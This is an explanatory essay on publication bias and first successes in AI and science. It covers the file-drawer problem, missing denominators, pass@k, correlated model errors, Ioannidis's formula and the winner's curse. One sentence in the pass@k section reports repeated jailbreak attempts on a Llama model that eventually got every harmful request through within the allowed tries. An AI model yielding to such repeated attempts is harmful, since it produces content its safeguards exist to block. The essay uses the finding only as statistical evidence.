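# Publication bias and first successes: what one headline milestone shows when many projects attempt the same task

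## Why one success can say little about capability

Hard problems often have many groups working on them, and the public mostly hears from the group that finishes first. Suppose 50 teams are trying to solve the same problem, and each has a 2% chance of solving it in a given year. The teams are equally able, and none is getting better. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that some team succeeds within the year and reporters credit it with a breakthrough.

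In this example, the winning team has a 2% chance of solving the next problem of the same difficulty within a year, the same as each of the 49 teams that got no publicity. Reporters will ask what the winners did differently and will find something, because every team does something differently, but that difference would not explain the win.

A *first success* is the earliest publicly reported completion of a task that several projects were attempting. *Equivalent projects* have the same chance of succeeding, so luck decides which one wins. Real projects are rarely equivalent, because some have better people or more money. A stronger project is more likely to win, so a win is some evidence of strength. But the announcement looks the same whether 50 equivalent projects were competing or one was far ahead, and a reader who knows only about the winner can't tell which.

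### Three claims in one headline

Readers of a headline like "AI solves decades-old problem" tend to conclude that the result is true, that nobody had done it before, and that AI has become more capable. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Mathematics gives the cleanest case of the first, because anyone with the skill can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, and Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. The next day a group of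 independent mathematicians reported that they had run several Lean checkers over it and that the steps were valid. Claude might have failed at the problem once beforehand or ten thousand times, and the proof would be just as sound. (Statistical findings are less fortunate, since enough tries at a statistical test will turn up a false positive.)

A literature search is needed to check whether a result is new, because even a correct proof may already have been published. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the extra power of AI in mathematics seemed in earlier years to come from digging up long-forgotten proofs in obscure references. Finding such a proof is useful, but it doesn't solve an open problem.

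Failed attempts matter when a success is used as evidence of ability. A system that solves a problem on its first try is very different from one that needs five thousand tries, even if both produce the same proof. At $100 a try, the first proof would cost $100 and the second $500,000. The number of attempts also affects when the first success occurs. If only ten teams had taken part in the example above, the solution would probably have come some years later, and observers would have dated the breakthrough to a different year even though no team was any better or worse.

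### What it takes to have an ability

Philosophers disagree about whether a lucky success shows an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) recounts Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. Kenny concluded that doing a thing does not imply having the ability to do it. Others distinguish two senses of "able". Alfred Mele grants that a person who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so in a thin sense, but reserves a stronger sense for acts over which the person has some control. On Romy Jaster's account, a person has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she means to. This account also covers the good golfer who misses an easy putt, because a single hit or miss does not determine whether someone has an ability.

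Researchers can measure the proportion for AI systems, but they disagree about how high it must be to count as "capability", and they use the word in incompatible ways. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates "accuracy", the chance of a correct answer in a single try, from "capability", which is whether a correct answer is among the responses the model can generate. A question counts as within the model's capability if the chance of a correct answer per try exceeds a small threshold, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a much stricter standard. A model that fails all 128 attempts at a task probably has a true success rate below about 2.3%, and the paper treats any task below that rate as effectively impossible for the model. A task counts as feasible only if its success probability is well above zero,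 a requirement meant to exclude "lucky guesses".

Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 200 tries. It has the capability under the looser threshold in the 2025 paper, but almost none under the 2026 paper's standard. Neither usage is wrong. Someone who needs a proof only has to get it once, and may be willing to pay for 200 tries if a computer can pick out the correct one. But predicting how the model will do on the next problem requires knowing its success rate.

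For judging milestones, *capability* means the chance that a system succeeds at a given kind of task on a given budget, as distinct from whether it has ever succeeded. The definition includes the budget because an unchanged system will succeed more often with more time or more tries. A first success shows that the chance was above zero, but it could have been 90% or one in a thousand.

### The file drawer

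People were reporting successes and keeping quiet about failures long before AI. *Recognising, investigating and dealing with incomplete and biased reporting of clinical research* (Dickersin and Chalmers, 2010) traces complaints about this habit back to Francis Bacon, who observed in the 17th century that the human intellect is "more moved by affirmatives than by negatives". Researchers began to investigate it systematically only in the second half of the 20th century, starting with surveys of what journals published.

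Theodore Sterling published the best known of the early surveys in 1959. *Addressing reporting biases* (Sterne, Egger and colleagues, 2017), a chapter of the handbook that medical reviewers use, reports that of the 294 studies he surveyed from psychology journals in the 1950s, 97.3% rejected the null hypothesis of no effect at the 5% level. This means that data at least as extreme as theirs would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no effect. When Sterling and co-workers repeated the survey in 1995, the figure was 95.6% for the psychology journals and 85.4% for three medical and public health journals.

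Researchers' hypotheses are probably not correct as often as published results suggest. But as Sterne and colleagues point out, a survey of published results is only indirect evidence of publication bias, because nobody knows what share of all the hypotheses researchers tested were correct. Psychologists might, in principle, have tested almost nothing but real effects. Settling the question would require counting the studies that were never published.

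Rosenthal (1979) named the problem of those missing studies in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. He described an extreme case in which there are no real effects, and the journals are filled with the 5% of studies that are significant by chance while the other 95% sit in file drawers in the laboratory. He did not claim that psychology was in this state. Because readers of the journals can't tell how many studies went unreported, he proposed calculating how many unreported null results it would take to overturn a published conclusion. If a handful would be enough, the conclusion is fragile.

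*Publication bias* is the tendency to publish positive or striking findings more often than null or negative ones. *Reporting bias* is the broader tendency to announce successes and stay silent about failures in any medium, including journals, company blogs and social media. Neither requires anyone to be dishonest. Surveys of investigators, which Dickersin and Chalmers review, show that almost all unpublished medical studies were unpublished because the researchers never submitted them, usually, they said, because the results did not interest them. Similarly, a team that has spent six months failing to prove a theorem has nothing to announce.

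In the extreme case of Rosenthal's drawer, the published findings are false, but in a race for a milestone the published result may be true and even have a machine-checked proof. The error is then in what readers conclude about the people or the system that produced the result, so better checking of results does not correct it.

### The missing denominator

Like Sterling's survey, most milestone announcements lack a *denominator*, the number of attempts or problems from which the reported successes came. A team of four mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind that writes and refines computer programs, on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine reports that it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of them. It equalled the existing record in 36 and fell short in the other eight. If the team had announced only the 23 improvements, each announcement would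 have been accurate, but readers couldn't have known whether the system improves on the best known solution one time in three or one time in three hundred.

The attempts behind a success usually need to be counted in more than one way. The winning team may have run its system many times on the problem, and it may also have tried other problems without reporting them. Other teams may have tried the same problem and failed. The winning team can disclose its own runs and the problems it abandoned, but it usually doesn't know how many other teams tried.

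Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the AlphaEvolve project, told Quanta Magazine that current models are achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao writes that most of the evidence about what AI can do in mathematics comes from outside controlled conditions. People announce their successes but not their failures, and they often do not disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing power and human help they used, or how much of the answer was already in earlier literature.

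For most of the essay, Tao assumes that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research mathematics, and considers how mathematicians should respond. But he objects to the quality of the evidence. He writes out the disputed claim with its details left open: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields with some success rate. Each "some" needs to be specified. A first success establishes these details for the tool, the task and the field, but not for the success rate, and usually not for the expense or the supervision.

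Tao endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, a June 2026 set of recommendations that includes adding a section on tools and computing resources to mathematics papers. This would help readers see what resources a success took, but it would reveal less about the number of attempts, since teams that fail seldom write a paper. Tao also wants new venues for negative and partial results, and less prestige for being first. Those suggestions address the problem more directly, but they require a change in habits that has proved very hard to make in medicine.

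### Telling luck from a rise in ability

Evidence supports the claim that ability has risen to the extent that it would be more likely if ability had risen than if it had stayed the same. In the example of the 50 teams, a success within the year was likely either way, so one success is very weak evidence that ability rose.

The most direct way to tell skill from luck is to have the winner try again. Kenny's darts player is easy to expose by having him throw twenty more darts. If the team that solved one problem goes on to solve a good share of the next ten of similar difficulty, luck soon stops being a plausible explanation. The ten have to be chosen beforehand, and the team has to report on all of them, or the results could again be selected for success. A *fixed-list test* is an evaluation of this kind, with its problems and budget set in advance and a result reported for every problem.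 Tao singles out one called First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute ten research problems whose solutions they know but have never posted online. In its second batch, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution from the four AI systems tested. That figure counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it, so no single system need have solved seven.

A high score still doesn't show that capability has risen unless an older system does worse on the same list of problems with the same budget. This comparison matters more for AI than it did for human teams, because running a model again is so cheap. If a laboratory makes a hundred times as many attempts this year as last year, first successes will become more frequent even if the chance of success per attempt stays the same. Whether the gain came from more attempts or a better model may not matter to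 people who care only about how many problems get solved, but it should matter a good deal to anyone forecasting what the next model will do.

A success is also better evidence of capability if people named the task before anyone achieved it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that after earlier AI results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Yudkowsky considers the Riemann hypothesis different because for three decades people had named it in advance as the result to watch for.

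The argument is good, and the history of the problem strengthens it. Mathematicians had been failing to prove the hypothesis since 1859. If the field had ever resembled the 50 teams with their 2% chances, somebody would almost certainly have succeeded within a decade or so. The chance per attempt must have been tiny, which makes the success hard to attribute to luck without a change in ability. The size of that change remains uncertain. A proof that took Claude a few runs with light guidance would suggest a far more capable system than one that took an enormous number of runs with an expert steering, but the 17-million-line proof would look the same in both cases.

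## The chance that at least one of many equal projects succeeds

The calculation for the 50 teams works for any number of projects. If n equivalent projects each make one attempt with probability p of succeeding, and one project's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case somebody succeeds:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

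The average number of successes is np. If an AI system tries each of 600 open problems once, with a 1% chance on each, it will solve six on average, and the chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.99^600, or 99.8%. (Lists of that size exist. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) picked the test problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* from 652 open problems on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions.) The system's developers could announce six correct proofs even though it fails on 99% of its attempts.

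| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 600 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 45% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 95% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The table shows 63% twice, for 1,000 attempts at 0.1% and for 100 attempts at 1%. In both cases np, the expected number of successes, is 1, and when p is small the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on np. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives an upper bound of np and a lower bound of 1 − e^(−np) for this chance, where e is about 2.718. The lower bound is 63% when np is 1 and 95% when np is 3. So once the expected number of successes in a field reaches three, a first success is close to certain, whether the field makes sixty attempts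 at 5% or three thousand at 0.1%.

### More attempts bring the date forward

Suppose the projects keep trying, and each has a chance p of succeeding in any given week. The chance that at least one succeeds that week is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to np when np is small. An event with a chance of q each week takes 1/q weeks to happen on average, so the expected wait for the first success is about 1/(np) weeks.

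If p is 0.1% a week, a single project would take 1,000 weeks on average to succeed, or about 19 years. With ten projects, the first success would take about 100 weeks on average, and with a hundred, about ten weeks. (For a thousand projects the rule gives one week, but the exact answer is 1.6 weeks, because np is no longer small.) Going from ten projects to a hundred brings the expected first success forward by about 20 months, even though no project has improved.

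A growing field can produce a series of first successes this way. Suppose the number of projects doubles every year while their ability stays fixed, and each milestone is a tenth as likely per attempt as the one before. The number of projects takes about 3.3 years to grow tenfold, so the milestones will fall roughly 3.3 years apart. On a chart, this would look like steady growth in ability. Real fields usually gain both projects and ability, and a list of milestone dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

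As for who gets there first, equal projects have equal chances, so each of the n wins with probability 1/n. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, apply the same formula to public competitions in which many teams submit a program to one test. They note that programs with the same true accuracy are equally likely to come top. (The top score also tends to exceed the winner's true accuracy, which is a separate problem.)

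### How much one success should change an estimate

Suppose a reader is unsure whether an AI system succeeds on 5% or 0.5% of attempts at a certain kind of problem, and then hears of a success. The standard way to decide how much to change the odds is to use the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. A ratio of 10 in favour of 5% multiplies the odds on 5% by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

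The likelihood ratio depends on what the reader observed. If they named one attempt beforehand and it succeeded, the ratio is 5% divided by 0.5%, or 10. If they know only that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded, the ratio is 99.4% divided by 39.4%, or about 2.5. For at least one success in 1,000 attempts, it is about 1.01, because a success was almost certain under either hypothesis.

Now suppose the developers report all 100 attempts, and exactly one succeeded. The probability of exactly one success is 100 × p × (1 − p)^99. That is 3.1% if p is 5% and 30.4% if p is 0.5%, so the evidence favours the *lower* capability by about ten to one.

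| What the reader knows | Probability if p is 5% | Probability if p is 0.5% | Likelihood ratio | Belief in 5%, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, named in advance, succeeded | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 91% |
| At least one of 100 succeeded | 99.4% | 39.4% | 2.5 | 72% |
| At least one of 1,000 succeeded | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 1.01 | 50% |
| Exactly one of 100 succeeded | 3.1% | 30.4% | 0.1 | 9% |

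The same success can count for or against a system, depending on whether the reader knows the other projects' results. "At least one success" covers any number from one to a hundred. A system with a 5% success rate would average five successes in a hundred projects and would very rarely have exactly one. A reader who hears only that a project succeeded has to allow for four or five more successes. The full report shows that there were no others, which removes nearly all of the support for a 5% rate.

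The same calculation works one attempt at a time. The success multiplies the odds on 5% by 10. Each failure multiplies them by 0.95/0.995, or about 0.955, so a single failure barely changes them. Together, the 99 failures multiply the odds by about 0.01. Each failure is weak evidence and therefore easy to leave out of an announcement, but many failures together can outweigh a success.

The value that best fits one success in 100 is 1%. The ratio shows only which of the two candidates fits better, not that 0.5% is correct.

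### When nobody knows how many tried

Most announcements leave n out. Readers can still borrow the idea behind Rosenthal's file-drawer calculation and ask how many unreported failures would cancel the success. In the comparison of 5% with 0.5%, the answer is about 50. That many unreported failures is plausible for a laboratory that can start 50 runs in a morning, but not for a mathematician who spends a year on each attempt.

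Another way is to put probabilities on n itself. Suppose the reader thinks that one, 100 and 1,000 attempts are equally likely. The right method is to average the probability of a success over the three values of n, separately for each capability level, and then divide. That gives 68% for the higher capability and 46% for the lower, a ratio of only about 1.5. Averaging the three ratios of 10, 2.5 and 1.01 would give 4.5, which is wrong because it ignores that a success is itself a sign that n was large, since a single attempt would probably have produced nothing to announce.

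Having the winner try again, as with Kenny's darts player, solves this problem because the reader then knows n exactly. In this example, a single new attempt, named in advance, is worth a factor of 10 if it succeeds, far more than the original announcement was worth to someone who suspected there had been a thousand tries.

### One per cent of tries, or one per cent of problems

So far every attempt has had the same chance of success. But problems differ in difficulty, and very different situations can produce the same average success rate. Suppose a system tries each of 600 problems once and solves six. Every problem might have a 1% chance per try, or six might be certain and the other 594 impossible for that system. A single pass over the list can't distinguish the two cases.

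A hundred tries at each of the 600 problems would distinguish the two cases. If every problem has a 1% chance of being solved per try, the system will solve about 63% of them, or 380. If 1% are certain to be solved and the rest are impossible, it will solve the same six as it did with one try each, and the developers will have paid a hundred times as much without solving any more.

In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, a note for mathematicians, Rybin (2026) estimates that GPT-5.5-Pro, an OpenAI model current in May 2026, has a 0.4% success rate on minor open problems in a single attempt. He then asks whether such models can solve 0.4% of open problems or can solve any problem 0.4% of the time. He thinks it is mostly the former, but says more experiments are needed to be sure.

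How much repeated tries help depends on how difficulty is spread across the problems. Suppose a model solves 0.4% of minor open problems with one try at each. If every problem has a 0.4% chance per try, 100 tries at each would solve about a third of them. If the model can solve only a fixed 0.4% of the problems, the extra tries would add nothing. In an intermediate case, 4% of the problems have a 10% chance per try and the rest are hopeless, so 100 tries would solve about 4%.

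A simple experiment would help show whether the model was lucky: rerun it on the problems it has already solved. If its chance on each problem is 0.4%, it will almost never repeat a success, but if the problems are easy for it, it will solve them every time. When Adamczewski and Bloom reran a model on Erdős problems, it solved some of them on every run and others on only one run in three.

### pass@k and repeated sampling

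A standard measure of an AI model's success over several tries is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues made it widely known in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where they credited it to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote computer programs, on 164 programming tasks with automatic tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

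Estimating pass@k takes some care. The obvious method is to measure the single-try rate on each problem and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^k, but Chen and colleagues show that the result is biased. They instead generate more samples than they need, say N, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k samples would contain a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a model solves a problem once in 200 samples, a random 100 of those samples have a 50% chance of including the correct one. The estimate of pass@100 is therefore 50%, compared with 39% from the obvious method.

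Later experiments were larger. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) took up to 10,000 samples per problem from models that are now old. The table compares some of their results and the Codex result with what the formula would predict if every problem in the set were equally hard.

| Model and problems | One try | Many tries | Prediction if all problems were equally hard |
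|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, short programming tasks | 28.8% | 70.2% (100 tries) | over 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, repairs to real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 tries) | over 99.9% |
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 tries) | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 tries) | over 99.9% |

The numbers for many tries are far higher than those for one, but well below the equal-difficulty prediction. If the problems had been all-or-nothing, the two sets of numbers would have been equal. Some models do face problems they cannot solve at all. For example, none of the eight Pythia models solved a single competitive programming problem in 10,000 tries. Rybin's two readings are therefore best treated as the ends of a scale, and his 0.4% could fall almost anywhere along it.

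With extra tries, a weaker model can also outperform a stronger one. DeepSeek solved 56% of the software repairs with 250 tries, compared with 43% for the best single-try result from any system at the time. Five tries with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the repairs for a total of $10.80, while one try with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. Anyone comparing the two models by their best announced results would want to know how many tries each had.

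Repeated attempts help only if a person or program can recognise a correct answer among them. On a set of mathematics problems without an automatic checker, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000 for one Llama model. But when they chose a final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can identify a correct proof, so many attempts can lead directly to a first success.

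#### Why the curve flattens

The simple formula holds for each problem taken alone. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined the Pythia models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems and found that, for every problem, the chance that all tries fail shrank exponentially with the number of tries. The average of that chance over all the problems shrank much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of tries. The researchers attribute the difference to a tail of very hard problems. The easy problems are solved in the first few tries, and after that the average depends on problems where each try has a tiny chance of success.

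If every problem has a 50% chance of being solved on each try, seven tries leave fewer than 1% unsolved. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average is still 50%, but the share unsolved after k tries is 1/(k + 1), so it takes 99 tries to get down to 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues also explain an exception. When researchers repeatedly tried to trick one Llama model into breaking its rules, the share of harmful requests that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law. There was no tail of hard cases, because every request succeeded within the permitted number of tries.

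A similar pattern appears in unsolved mathematics. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, ran AI models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, with a spending cap on each attempt. The share resolved rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the conjectures at up to $50 each. If all the conjectures had been equally hard, ten such attempts at each would have resolved 97%, whereas the trend points to about 40% for the same total spending. The comparison is rough, since one long attempt with ten times the budget isn't the same as ten fresh ones.

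#### How many tries are enough to know

Testing on more problems won't settle Rybin's question, as Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. If evaluators make n tries at each problem and pool the counts, the results determine pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, the results generally leave a range of possible values, however many problems the evaluators add. With one try per problem, evaluators can learn only the average success rate.

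Two tries per problem would separate the extreme readings of Rybin's figure. If the model has a 0.4% chance on every problem, it will solve about one in 62,500 both times. If it always solves the same 0.4% of problems and never the rest, it will solve one in 250 both times. The mixtures in between are harder to tell apart. Singh and Singh used the 10,000-sample data from Brown and colleagues to examine what evaluators would have known with only 16 tries per problem. The highest share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 tries that was consistent with the data was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and the problem set.

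Forecasters can narrow the range by assuming a shape for how difficulty is distributed. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a standard statistical family, the beta-binomial, and allocates more samples to the hard problems. Singh and Singh don't object to such forecasts, but they point out that the result depends partly on the assumed shape. In one of their four test cases, a beta-binomial forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of at least 85.

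Adding problems is still the right choice for estimating a model's average score. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, calculate that 10,000 tries at one problem are then worth only about two independent observations, because most of the variation lies between problems. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a precise average and a good estimate of what repeated tries would achieve.

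#### Better models and more tries

Comparing the pass@k curves of an old and a new model at the same k can also help separate an improvement in the model from an increase in tries. Which model does better can depend on k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work on models trained by rewarding correct answers. That training often raised success on a single try without increasing the share of problems the model could solve in a large number of tries, and sometimes it reduced that share.

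*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. After this kind of training, a model could solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, though it could no longer solve some others. Some of these changes could be luck. If a model has a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts about 46% of the time. Given another 256 attempts without any further training, it would solve the problem at least once more often than not. Rerunning the model from before this training would show how much of the change was luck.

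Comparing at the same k also requires knowing what counts as one try. Rybin notes that OpenAI has not published the structure of GPT-5.5-Pro, but he thinks it probably runs between 5 and 100 copies of the ordinary model in parallel and combines their work. If he is right, his 0.4% figure for "one go" already covers many tries by a weaker system.

### Attempts that fail together

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which may be badly wrong when the projects all use the same model or models trained on much the same text. In the extreme case, they all succeed or all fail together. A hundred projects with a 1% chance each would then have a 1% chance of producing any success, compared with 63% if they were independent. The expected number of successes would still be one, but the actual number would be either a hundred or zero.

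Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* is an unusually full record of how repeated attempts can fail in similar ways. It covers all eleven separate runs a model made at a problem he had contributed to a collection of very hard mathematics questions. All eleven began with the same three steps, and one got the right answer. Three others ended in numerical guesses, all too high by 6.4% to 6.8%. The observed success rate is about 9%, but the true rate could easily be 1% or 30%.

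Even such similar runs can be nearly independent. Bay and Yearick tested this on a small Llama model with 500 mathematics problems, using five separate sessions of 256 tries at each. Once they allowed for the difficulty of the problem, they found almost no further correlation between tries. A model's habits, such as always starting in the same way, affect its chance of solving a particular problem and may make that chance very low, but they add almost no correlation beyond that. So 1 − (1 − p)^n works well for one model on one problem, provided that p is the chance on that problem and not an average over a list. With the average, the formula gives an upper limit on the share of the list that n tries will solve.

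Developers can also vary the attempts. Chen and colleagues found that the best setting for output randomness in one of their models was 0.2 for one try and 0.8 for 100. More randomness makes each try a little worse but the set more varied. Someone who needs only one success will therefore set up the same model differently from someone who needs it to be reliable.

Switching to another company's model adds limited variety. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong on a widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The figure was slightly higher for two models from the same company, and it rose with the models' accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine different models judging answers was worth only about two independent judges. That number applies to averaging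 votes, so it doesn't belong in the formula for the chance of at least one success.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this more directly by running 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the number predicted from how often pairs of models fail together. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of the problems might have had faulty answer keys, a flaw Brown and colleagues found in another set. But if the pattern holds, there are some problems that a 68th project of the same kind would be unlikely to solve.

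A first success is stronger evidence when the attempts are correlated. The ratio of 1.01 for at least one success in 1,000 attempts assumed that the attempts were independent. If 1,000 teams run the same model on the same problem and can only succeed or fail together, they amount to one attempt, and the ratio goes back up to 10. The success is then evidence about the model they all used, but not about the team that announced it first. Knowing that 1,000 teams were trying is therefore not enough to conclude that a success was bound to happen.

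### When the teams are not equal

If some projects are better than others, winning is some evidence that the winner is one of the better ones. As long as success in any short period is rare, a project's chance of coming first is roughly its own p divided by the sum of every project's p. Suppose one team among 100 has a 5% chance of success per year and each of the others has a 0.5% chance. The chances add up to 54.5%, so the strong team comes first about 9% of the time. It is ten times as likely to win as any particular rival, but one of the other 99 teams will usually come first.

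For a reader who doesn't know which team is the strong one, a single win therefore raises the probability for the winner from 1% to about 9%. If the same team wins a second race of the same kind, the probability rises to about 50%, and after a third it is 91%. (Each win multiplies the odds by ten, starting from 1 to 99.)

These figures assume that all 100 teams entered every race and made the same number of attempts. If p is the same for every attempt, a laboratory that makes ten times as many attempts as each of its rivals will win ten times as often as each of them. Three wins in a row would then be as much evidence of a large budget as of a good system.

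## When the winning result may be false or its score too high

When success depends on a statistical test, many attempts can produce a false win. A useless drug will occasionally pass a trial because the patients who took it happened to recover faster. If enough teams test the drug, at least one will probably report that it works.

### Ten teams testing one hypothesis

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the probability that a hypothesis is true when at least one of n teams testing it has found a statistically significant result:

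PPV = R(1 − β^n) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)^n − Rβ^n)

PPV stands for positive predictive value, the share of positive findings that are true. R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those the field tests. α is the chance, usually 5%, that a team gets a positive result when the hypothesis is false. β is the chance that a team misses a real effect, so 1 − β, the study's *power*, is the chance of detecting one. The formula assumes that the teams work independently, have equal power and report honestly.

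Suppose a field tests 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true and 1,000 are false, so R is 0.1. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.2, if one team tests each hypothesis, 80 of the true ones and, by chance, 50 of the false ones will get positive results, so about 62% of the positive findings are true. If ten teams test each hypothesis, nearly all 100 true ones will get at least one positive result. But each false hypothesis now has ten chances of a false positive, and 401 of the 1,000 will get at least one. Only about 20% of the hypotheses with a positive result are then true.

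| Teams testing each hypothesis | True hypotheses with at least one positive result | False hypotheses with at least one positive result | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| 2 | 96 | 98 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 226 | 31% |
| 10 | 100 | 401 | 20% |
| 50 | 100 | 923 | 10% |

The hypotheses had a 9% prior probability of being true, and learning that at least one of fifty teams got a positive result raises that probability only to about 10%. The likelihood ratio for at least one positive result falls from 16 with one team to 2.5 with ten and 1.08 with fifty, because with enough attempts one is likely to succeed even if the hypothesis is false. Similarly, one success among a thousand AI runs is weak evidence of the AI's ability, because even a weak AI may succeed once in that many attempts.

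In a more extreme example, Ioannidis supposes that ten of 100,000 gene variants affect the risk of schizophrenia and that a study has a 60% chance of detecting each one. A positive result from a single team raises the probability that a variant affects risk from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. If ten teams test the same variant and at least one gets a positive result, the formula gives 2.5 in 10,000 (the paper prints 1.5, apparently a slip). He concludes that findings are less likely to be true in "hot" fields, where many teams study the same questions.

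### Pooling and replication

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, called this conclusion a fallacy. They accepted the calculation but pointed out that it applies to a reader who knows only that "one or more were positive". A study considered on its own is just as trustworthy in a hot field as in a quiet one. Otherwise, nobody could interpret a trial without finding out how many other teams were running similar ones.

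Both sides can be right, as the example of 1,100 hypotheses shows. If ten teams test each one, the 100 true hypotheses produce 800 positive studies and the 1,000 false ones produce 500. So 62% of all positive studies are correct, the same share as with one team. But the correct studies come in groups of about eight per hypothesis, while most false hypotheses with any positive result have only one. A reader who saw every study could easily tell the true hypotheses from the false ones. The 20% applies to a reader who hears of only one positive result per hypothesis, as happens if the first team to finish gets the attention and nobody hears from the rest.

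Ioannidis (2007) replied, in a letter with the same main title as his original paper, that his equations were not erroneous. He argued that teams competing in secret may highlight their positive results selectively, but agreed that having many teams leads to genuine progress when they make all their results available and combine them. So the disagreement about hot fields is mostly about how often readers see only the winners, and someone reading about a first success usually does. (The broader claim in his title is a separate dispute. Goodman and Greenland consider it unproven, and *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics have called the model's assumptions pessimistic.)

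Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the formula to cases where several teams get a positive result. With R at 0.1 and 80% power, the PPV is 90% if at least three of ten studies are positive. The rarer true hypotheses are, the more confirmation a reader needs. Reaching a PPV of 70% takes two positive studies out of ten if R is 0.5, but eight if R is 0.0001.

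The words "at least" matter a great deal here, because if a reader learns that *exactly* three of the ten studies were positive, the probability that the hypothesis is true is below 1%. A real effect would have produced about eight positive results. Each positive study multiplies the odds by 16 and each negative one by about 0.21, so seven negatives outweigh three positives. Moonesinghe and colleagues warn that replication works only when reporting is not selective, and that a combined analysis may find no effect even when the required number of studies were positive.

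One new study can greatly change how likely a hypothesis is to be true if researchers commit in advance to reporting it. In the ten-team example, a hypothesis with at least one positive result has a 20% chance of being true. A positive result from an eleventh team, chosen beforehand, raises that to 80%, and a negative one lowers it to 5%. In practice, replication has often been disappointing. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, they had consistently replicated only six.

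### The winner's curse

Many AI results are scores, which can be too high without being entirely false. The best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's true performance, because a test score reflects both ability and luck, and the top scorer has probably had good luck. This tendency is called the *winner's curse*. Reporting only the highest score out of n tries, or only the one success, is called *best of n*.

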